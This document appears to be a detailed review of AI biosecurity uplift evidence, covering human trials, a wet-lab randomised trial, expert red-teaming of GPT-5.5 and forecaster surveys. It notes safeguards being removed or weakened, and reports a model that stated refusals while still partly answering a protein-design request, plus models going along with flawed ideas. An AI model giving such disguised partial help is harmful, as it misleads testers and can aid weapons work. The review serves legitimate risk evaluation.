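In May 2025, Anthropic published a trial with its report on Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had either Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

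The control group averaged 25 per cent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent. Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4. With groups this small, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, but the gap of 38 percentage points between the Opus 4 and control groups was large enough to detect.

Deloitte's graders also found that every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained critical failures. A score of 63 per cent does not mean a 63 per cent chance of success, because a plan can get most things right and still contain an error that ruins it. But participants had only two days, and a persistent attacker might find and fix some of the errors.

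Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep risk acceptable, while fivefold or more would add significant risk. The uplift from Opus 4 was below 2.8-fold, but Anthropic judged it too close to that figure to be reassuring and released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. That caution was statistically reasonable. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 percentage points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If these margins are 95 per cent intervals, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.4 and 4.4. If they are standard deviations, the range is about 1.7 to 3.7, which still includes 2.8.

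The trial could not have reached the fivefold threshold, because the control group averaged 25 per cent and even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced a ratio of only 4. Ratios are a poor basis for an upper threshold when the control group does moderately well.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the result as an important update to RAND's null finding, on the grounds that models had improved greatly since 2023. They had, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards, used a different task and scored it differently from RAND. Anthropic's comparison of its own models is better evidence that uplift depends on the model. Under the same rubric, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a 1.53-fold uplift, compared with 1.70-fold and 2.53-fold for the two newer models.

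Few other companies were publishing such evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It omitted OpenAI's 2024 trial, apparently because it counted only recent models. Walsh had warned that company-funded studies would always raise suspicions of a conflict of interest, but also that independent researchers often cannot get the unreleased or unrestricted models that OpenAI and Anthropic used. Anthropic's description omits how it assigned people to groups and whether the graders knew who had used Claude.

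### Trials with trained biologists

In its next trials, Anthropic tested whether Claude could help people with PhD-level training write a detailed protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Deloitte designed the task and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol useless.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8 per cent on the rubric, 1.97 times the average of the eleven people in the control group. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of more than twofold, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal of growing capability. The protocols written with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures, so the result met neither threshold. An average score one percentage point higher would have met the uplift threshold, and chance could easily move the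 average of ten people by more than that.

Comparisons with earlier models depend on whether the gain is expressed as a ratio or in percentage points. In a previous trial of the same kind, Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold, so by ratio Opus 4.5 was only slightly more helpful. But the published ratios imply that Opus 4 raised the average score by about 22 percentage points and Opus 4.5 by about 33, or about 50% more. Part of the difference may come from the extra time, because Anthropic allowed four days in the later trial and two in the earlier one.

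Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The graders received 33 protocols, 28 from human participants and five that the model produced by itself. Six participants had only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used Mythos Preview without safeguards. Each participant had 16 hours of working time.

The biologists using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, averaging 4.3 critical failures. However, nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the group that had used the older Opus 4.5. A newer model is unlikely to be less helpful, so this probably reflects the small groups and having three days instead of four. Small differences between trials are therefore weak evidence of differences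 between models.

Anthropic had also changed its standard for concern. In November, fewer than 4.5 critical failures would have been an important signal. In April, Anthropic treated a result as notable only if the average was below 1.8, explaining that the procedure was already known and published. Mythos Preview's average was below 4.5 but not below 1.8. Anthropic had described the November threshold as highly conservative and said it might change, but someone who read only the April report would not know that the model had crossed it.

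In a second trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario using the model. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. Anthropic describes no control group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had helped. This makes the trial closer to expert red-teaming than to an uplift trial.

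Two months later, Anthropic said it thought its newer model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

### Zhang and colleagues' trial with novices

Zhang and colleagues reported the largest gains for novices in their February 2026 trial. They gave people eight sets of biology tasks, most of which had previously been used as benchmarks only for models. The sets were the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench, ABC-Bench, tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, short-answer biology questions, a long virology design task, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

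Ten participants from fields such as English, philosophy and political science worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between using models and using only the internet, so each served as their own control. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to work on a programming or design task with or without models.

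Participants with AI access could choose from several public models and compare their answers, whereas most earlier trials had offered a single model. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from midway through the study, Claude Opus 4. On the longest tasks, participants could work for up to 13 hours.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Statistically adjusted accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and just over 17 per cent with them, a simple ratio of about 3.5. The interval's width implies that the trial could have distinguished an odds ratio of about 1.6 from no effect, which makes it far more sensitive than the other trials.

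The gain varied considerably between tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models. On the human pathogen test, they scored 10.4 and 41.3 per cent. The largest gain was in designing DNA fragments, where the average rose from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent.

Only the long virology design task showed no benefit. The control group scored 58.2 per cent, and participants with models scored 53.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants, but not the models, the key research paper, so no one had to find the right source, a step models might have helped with. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence in either direction.

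Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the virology test, for instance, the experts averaged 22.2 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, so the result does not mean that a novice with AI would outperform an expert with AI.

Ten people are too few to represent novices in general, however many questions they answer, and some participants had tested language models before. Participants knew whether they were using AI, which might have affected their effort. A few also found questions from two of the public tests posted online. These limitations seem unlikely to explain the whole effect, given its size, but they make the exact figure less certain than the interval suggests.

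Zhang and colleagues also argue that safeguards barely hindered the participants, because 89.6 per cent of those with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so someone who never mentioned safeguards would count as having had no difficulty. Many benchmark questions also resemble ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, which a model may answer readily. Safeguards did not prevent large gains on these tasks, but the finding is weak evidence of what would happen if someone openly asked for help with a weapon.

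### Models alone and people with models

In the same trial, models working alone often did better than the people using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent for novices with models. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5 and 42.2 per cent. The novices would have scored much higher if they had copied the right model's answers.

Novices have no easy way to tell which answers to copy. About half of the participants with AI access expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and 83 per cent tried to verify what the models told them. When people who know little biology check an answer, they may reject a correct one or settle on a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants also judged their own success poorly. Those with models were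 right only about 45 per cent of the time when they said they were completely confident.

Some of the gap comes from the choice of comparison. If researchers report the best model's score on each test, they pick that model after seeing the results, while a participant has to guess which model will do best. On the human pathogen test, models alone averaged 41.1 per cent, almost exactly what novices scored when using them.

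Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, where novices using models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. However, this was one of the tests whose questions some participants had found online, which may partly explain the result.

Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview tested people with more expertise, PhD-level biologists who were not specialists in this kind of work. With the model's help, they averaged 4.3 critical failures in the virology protocol, while the model working by itself, with access to additional tools, averaged 4.0. All five of the model's attempts scored at or above the middle of the biologists' range. The biologists' training added little to what the model could do alone. The gap between models and their users could narrow if people learn to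 rely on models more, or if models need less guidance.

### Why the results look mixed

The table compares the main trials. The last column gives the smallest difference each trial could reliably detect. For the OpenAI and Anthropic trials, this difference is in standard deviations (SD) and assumes an 80 per cent chance of detection.

| Trial | With model / without | Model and safeguards | Task | Result | Detectable difference |
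|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 8 teams / 4 teams | Two public chatbots, safeguards on | Attack plan | −0.22 points out of 9 | About 1 point |
| OpenAI, 2024, biologists | 25 / 25 | GPT-4, no refusals | Five written tasks | +0.88 points out of 10 | 0.8 SD |
| OpenAI, 2024, students | 25 / 25 | GPT-4, safeguards on | Five written tasks | +0.25 points out of 10 | 0.8 SD |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 8–10 / 8–10 | Claude Opus 4, safeguards off | Acquisition plan | 2.53-fold | 1.4 SD |
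| Anthropic, November 2025 | 10 / 11 | Claude Opus 4.5, safeguards not stated | Virology protocol | 1.97-fold | 1.3 SD |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 10 in both conditions; 47 divided between them | Several public models, safeguards on | Eight sets of biology tasks | Odds ratio 4.16 | Odds ratio of about 1.6 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 12 / 6 | Claude Mythos Preview, safeguards off | Virology protocol | Significantly better; 4.3 critical failures out of 18 | 1.5 SD |

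The two trials from 2024 found no significant effect and most of the later ones found large gains, so an assessor could call these results mixed. But the two early trials barely conflict with each other. The top of RAND's interval is a gain of about a tenth of the scale, roughly the gain OpenAI found for its biologists. The scales measure different things, but neither trial clearly rules out the other's estimate.

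The later trials used much better models, and some also removed the safeguards. Removing safeguards cannot fully explain the later gains, because Zhang and colleagues found large gains with public models. Better models also do not guarantee a gain on every task, as the virology design task showed. None of these trials separated the two causes, which would require giving the same task to people using an older and a newer model, each with and without safeguards, alongside a control group.

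Test questions give credit for each right answer, while a protocol may need every critical step to be right. If the 18 critical failures in Anthropic's rubric were equally likely and independent, cutting the average number per protocol from 5.8 to 4.3 would raise the chance of a protocol with none from about 0.09 per cent to 0.74 per cent. That is roughly an eightfold improvement, yet more than 99 protocols in 100 would still fail. Real errors are neither equally likely nor independent, but the example shows how a model can substantially improve people's plans while graders still find a serious error in every one. Even a flawless plan would still have to be carried out, and testing whether people can do that requires a laboratory trial.

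## Controlled trials in the laboratory

Laboratory trials are rare, and Hong and colleagues have published the only large one. It is the best evidence so far on whether AI helps novices with physical work. But so few participants finished that the trial could rule out only a very large effect on the completion rate. Most of its evidence on smaller effects comes from the intermediate steps.

### How the trial worked

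Between June and August 2025, 153 people from the Boston area took part in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that normally block dangerous exchanges, so refusals are less likely to have hidden an effect than in RAND's trial of attack planning. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

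Participants attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made a dangerous virus. They provided a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instruction beyond safety training. Participants had to find their own methods and choose their own materials, and they could retry failed tasks as often as they liked.

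The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that anyone who failed one of these tasks would fail to make a virus.

Hong and colleagues registered the design before the trial began, and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Two coordinators collected samples under code names and mixed them, so the staff who judged the samples did not know which came from people with AI. The researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the sessions ended, and replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes while still blinded, so they could not have chosen them to favour one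 group.

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. They advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. The Forum's members are AI companies, which benefit from a finding of little uplift. Registration and blinding left them little opportunity to influence this result, but a board without funders would have been better.

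### The main result, worked by hand

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues report P = 0.759 from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76 per cent of the time. The P value is not the probability that AI has no effect.

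The uplift ratio, which statisticians call the risk ratio (RR) when it compares success rates, gives the size of the difference:

RR = (4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

So people with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish. To find the margin of error, statisticians usually take the logarithm of the ratio, which here has a standard error of

SE = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Nearly all of this error comes from the two small counts, 4 and 5, so adding thousands more people who failed would not reduce it. Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by e^(1.96 × 0.65), or about 3.6, gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. Either way, AI might have cut the chance of finishing by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

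One can also compare the hypothesis that AI makes no difference with the hypothesis that it doubles the chance of finishing. Neither specifies the underlying success rate, so a fair comparison uses the rate that best fits the data under each. If AI makes no difference, that rate is 5.9 per cent in both groups, or about 4.5 finishers in each. If AI doubles the chance, the rates are 7.8 per cent with AI and 3.9 per cent without, or about six finishers and three. The actual counts, four with AI and five without, are about 2.6 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

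This figure of 2.6 is a small likelihood ratio. Someone who had thought no effect and a doubling equally likely, and considered no other hypotheses, should now give them probabilities of about 72 and 28 per cent. The same calculation for a fivefold increase gives a ratio of nearly 40 to 1. The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not make these novices five times as likely to finish, but weak evidence against a doubling.

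### The floor effect

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, with or without help. Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At those rates, the trial would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference with about 75 people in each group.

The actual rates were much lower. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate itself.

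A trial can still detect an effect when its control group nearly always fails. If nobody without AI had finished, five finishers with AI would have been statistically significant (P = 0.03). This trial was limited because very few participants in the AI group finished either.

Despite the small counts, the results put a useful upper limit on the absolute success rate. Four of 77 novices finished, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 13 per cent, so it is unlikely that more than one in eight such novices would have finished with these models, in this laboratory and in this time. Even that limit may be too high for someone working alone, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project.

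### The separate tasks

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among everyone who entered the trial.

| Task | With AI (per cent) | Without AI (per cent) | Risk ratio (95 per cent interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82 | 78 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing human cells | 69 | 55 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
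| Assembling DNA | 16 | 18 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18 | 12 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The cell culture task came closest to showing a significant benefit from AI. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without (P = 0.025). This subgroup result is the only basis for saying that AI significantly raised success on a task, and it is weaker evidence than the full comparison. People who drop out after random assignment may differ between the groups, so excluding them can undo the balance that randomisation created. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks.

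The speed results give some support for a real benefit from AI. Over the whole trial, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02) and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The researchers found no clear difference in speed on the other core tasks.

The same people tended to succeed at several of the core tasks. If success on one task were unrelated to success on another, multiplying the three rates in the table would predict about one finisher without AI and one or two with it. There were five without AI and four with it. Some of the finishers were probably unusually able or persistent, and with so few such people, the main result depended heavily on how many happened to be in each group.

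### What the intermediate steps add

Pooling the tasks can recover information. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the data with mild starting assumptions to give a range of plausible effects. The model allowed for differences in participants' general skill and pulled each task's estimate towards the average, so that tasks with many successes informed the estimates for tasks with few.

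For a typical task of this kind, the statistical model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The raw ratio for the core sequence was only 0.79, but the pooled estimate is above 1 because it also uses evidence from the other tasks. Pooling is sensible if AI helps with all the tasks in broadly similar ways, but it would mislead if AI helps people grow cells but not assemble DNA, as the raw results hint.

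The upper limit of 2.62 does not extend to a whole project. If AI multiplied the chance of success on each of three independent tasks by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.9-fold. The model's lower estimate for the core sequence shows no such compounding, but small gains could build up over the additional stages of a longer project.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead on 21 steps, all except the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three. An early lead can therefore persist through later steps without further help from AI.

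To account for this, the researchers used ordinal regression, which treats each person's furthest step as a single result. The model compares the odds of getting at least as far as a given step:

odds with AI = OR × odds without AI

Here the odds ratio, OR, is the same for every step of a task. Suppose it is 1.5. If half of the control group passes an early step, 60 per cent of the AI group should pass it. If 10 per cent of the control group reaches the last step, about 14 per cent of the AI group should. The progress of someone who stops halfway therefore helps to estimate OR, but this information is lost if only finishers are counted.

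The model estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. The low end is odds of only about 4 to 1, and all these probabilities are for any benefit, however small. The model's main weakness is its assumption that AI helps equally at every step. If AI mostly helps people get started, the model will wrongly extend that benefit to the end. In DNA assembly, the AI group led at every step except the last, which fits this concern, though chance could also explain it.

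The results on the intermediate steps are therefore reasonable evidence that AI helped novices make progress, but they do not establish that more novices would eventually have finished. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who get further are more likely to finish given more time, but nobody extended the trial to test this.

### How well people used the models

Participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but use varied greatly, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, warns in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR that such trials may underestimate what people could achieve once they learn to use a model well.

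The trial offers only limited support for this explanation. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the estimate was so imprecise that a standard increase in use might have cut the odds of success by 29 per cent or raised them 2.7-fold. The heaviest users may also have been the people who were struggling the most. A better test would randomly assign some participants to receive much more training.

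As the weeks passed, participants with AI access became less convinced that it was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. This fits the idea that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain more from practice and demonstration than from text.

But the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported this in November 2026 in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the trial's transcripts. Their finding agrees with o3's score of less than half on SecureBio's virology test. It also agrees with Hong and colleagues' observation that, in the DNA task, people with AI requested materials sooner but requested the right ones at about the same rate.

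The two explanations have different implications for newer models. A model that gives better advice makes fewer errors, but it may do little for someone who cannot tell whether cells look healthy. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 gave more accurate answers to questions from old transcripts, which weakens the case for applying the 2025 result to them. However, this is not evidence that people using these models would complete more of the work.

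### Leakage and time limits

If people in a control group secretly use AI, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates AI's effect. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the control group's devices and network. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted that they had occasionally used AI for help with the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Even if all four had used AI as freely as the other group, a true gain of ten percentage points would have shrunk only to about 9.5. More people may have used AI than admitted it, but such use would have to be far more common to hide a large effect.

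The researchers also blocked email and messaging and banned participants from posting questions on forums. This isolated the effect of AI, but made both groups less like real attackers, who could ask other people for help. AI might help an attacker less if they have a knowledgeable friend, or more if they can use it to understand that friend's advice.

The time limit may matter more. The sessions allowed at most 156 hours of work, participants could not study the tasks at home, and some tasks became available only partway through the trial. A determined attacker could continue for months. Over that time, AI users might turn an early lead into a higher completion rate, or people without AI might catch up.

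### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the control group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

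The trial contradicted the second number. If the true rate with AI had been 27 per cent, the chance of four or fewer people finishing would have been about one in a million. But the forecasters could still be roughly right that AI doubles the chance of success, even if they badly misjudged how hard the tasks were.

The virologists' median forecasts were the furthest from the results, at 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. These forecasts imply only a 1.3-fold uplift, so the virologists mainly overestimated the novices' ability. The superforecasters' forecasts of 8 and 16 per cent were closer to the actual rates but implied a twofold uplift. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could partly be due to chance.

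Forecasters also estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. After they learned the results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, the median rose to 0.7 per cent. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to raise the risk of an outbreak less than fivefold.

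### Smaller laboratory studies

The task in the pilot reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* was too easy, the opposite of the large trial's problem. Romero-Severson and three colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five used the internet alone, and five also used OpenAI's o1. They had two attempts at a common three-day procedure in which bacteria produce a harmless protein.

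On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had completed it. Laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least as large as four to three half the time.

Staff also helped anyone who was stuck, which would tend to shrink the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that AI has room to make a difference. The later trial by Hong and colleagues shows the risk in that advice, because a task too hard for the control group may also be too hard for people with AI. A pilot large enough to estimate success rates in both groups would help researchers choose a suitable difficulty.

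Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should concentrate on how people use AI rather than on statistical significance. While developing the study, they tried a voice and video version of ChatGPT that repeatedly told people to press red buttons that did not exist on the equipment. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this, but some participants found that its long answers slowed the work down. Such details can explain why AI helps or fails, but a sample of ten people is too small to show how often it does either.

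The UK's AI Security Institute has also done laboratory studies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates or sample sizes for these studies and does not mention a control group, so readers cannot tell how many of the same novices would have succeeded with the internet alone. Persistence could also explain the link between interaction and success, because people who work on a task for longer may ask more questions. The claim is compatible with the larger trial, in which some novices succeeded in both the group with AI and the group without it.

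Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial as models improve and that the method could extend to people with more training, such as PhD students. No repeat appears to have been published. Forecasters who knew the 2025 result expected 7 per cent of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. A new trial with about 75 people in each group would be unlikely to distinguish either figure from the original 5.2 per cent.

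### Whether novices are the right people to test

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested whether AI helps trained biologists. Critics of the existing trials argue that this question is more urgent, because biologists know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. A company that waits for novices to succeed might therefore learn of the danger too late. Some past attackers also had scientific training. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific degrees, and American investigators concluded that a government anthrax researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

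One reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose a country has 200,000 trained biologists and 200 million other adults, and the same tiny fraction of each group wants to carry out an attack. There would then be a thousand untrained would-be attackers for every trained one, so raising each novice's chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point would add as many expected attacks as raising each biologist's chance by ten points. The example assumes that both groups are equally likely to want to attack and would cause equal harm, which may be false. It still shows why an uplift for novices can matter even if it is far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect.

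Another reason to study novices comes from *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, in which Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is a weak protection because some biological misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, more than the researchers had expected. But very few people completed all the core tasks, so success with one basic technique does not imply success with a longer project.

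The objection is strongest against treating the trial as evidence about all users, because a null result for novices cannot rule out a substantial benefit for biologists. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes another case the result does not cover, in which a novice plans an experiment with AI and trained staff or automated equipment carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and the large gains in computer-based trials would be more relevant.

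Trials with biologists are harder to run because, according to METR's post, experts are more difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ widely, so two small groups could be unequal before the trial begins. One solution is a crossover design, in which each person does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs about a fifth as many participants as a trial with two separate groups. However, people who start with AI may carry what they learned into the second task, which would make the benefit of AI look smaller than it is.

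## Expert red-teaming and developers' reports

No laboratory trial of trained biologists has been published, so much of the evidence about how much AI could help them comes from specialists who question models by hand. Developers weigh these findings alongside benchmarks and trials when they decide how to release a model. Both the questioning and the release decision involve far more judgement than scoring a test, and outsiders see only part of the reasoning.

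### How SecureBio red-teamed GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The separate filter that normally blocks dangerous biology exchanges was off, but the models could still refuse requests.

The version tested largely determines what a red team can learn. Testing with every safeguard on evaluates the product that the public will get, while turning off only the filter shows how well the model's own training prevents harmful answers. A version trained not to refuse comes closest to showing everything the model knows, which matters if someone later defeats the safeguards. SecureBio's experts could not fully explore GPT-5.5's knowledge because it often refused questions in the areas of virology that two of them knew best.

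Three experts with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models. They tested whether the models would answer high-risk questions and how much the models knew about dual-use biology, meaning research that can be used for good or harm. SecureBio also ran its benchmarks, which have fixed answers or scoring rubrics, but it describes no rubric for the conversations. The experts used their own judgement to compare GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, and found this difficult because the two models had different safeguards.

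The models usually discussed concepts and withheld practical detail, although the experts could weaken some refusals. The models' scientific reasoning impressed the experts. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a then-unpublished study. But it also misread a published paper and kept defending its false conclusion until the expert pointed out the error.

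Some refusals were less protective than they appeared. On one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but still scored points, because the alternative it offered met part of the original request. A tester who only counted refusals would have recorded all of these runs as safe.

The public received a summary of the conversations, some short quotations and SecureBio's conclusions. SecureBio did not publish the full conversations, a count of dangerous answers or a measure of how often the three experts agreed. Withholding the conversations is reasonable because they could help someone do harm. But without the count and the measure of agreement, it is hard to judge whether a different panel would have reached the same conclusions.

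### What the experts could not measure

SecureBio concluded that the models' tendency to withhold practical detail probably limits uplift for novices, but that the models may still help experienced people choose research directions and use specialised design tools. The conversations are good evidence that GPT-5.5 can give this kind of help, because one good answer is enough to prove it. But they don't measure how much anyone would gain, because no control group attempted the same work without the model. For example, the match with the unpublished study suggests that the model could plan like a working research group, but that group had produced its plan without the model.

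Failing to obtain dangerous help is weaker evidence than obtaining it. A team that made 60 independent attempts would get no dangerous answers about 5 per cent of the time if the model gave one in every twenty attempts on average, and 55 per cent of the time if it gave one in every hundred. A short exercise can therefore provide good evidence against common failures but little against rare ones. SecureBio also did not test systematically whether a determined user could defeat the safeguards.

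Some developers ask people to estimate the missing comparison. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, teams used the model on two research exercises, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

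If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the teams more than seven times faster. But nobody observed a team working without the model, and people are often poor judges of how much AI has helped them. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices who felt completely confident in answers they had reached with AI were right less than half the time. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model was partly speeding up the writing of plans that probably would not work.

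### Testing expert judgement with forecasts

Red-teamers rarely state their conclusions in a form that later events could prove wrong, but experts in forecasting studies do so by giving probabilities in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

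The median expert put this chance at 0.3 per cent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, the median was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to defeat and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

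Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, however, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people do physical work, expecting about five times as many novices to finish with AI as actually did.

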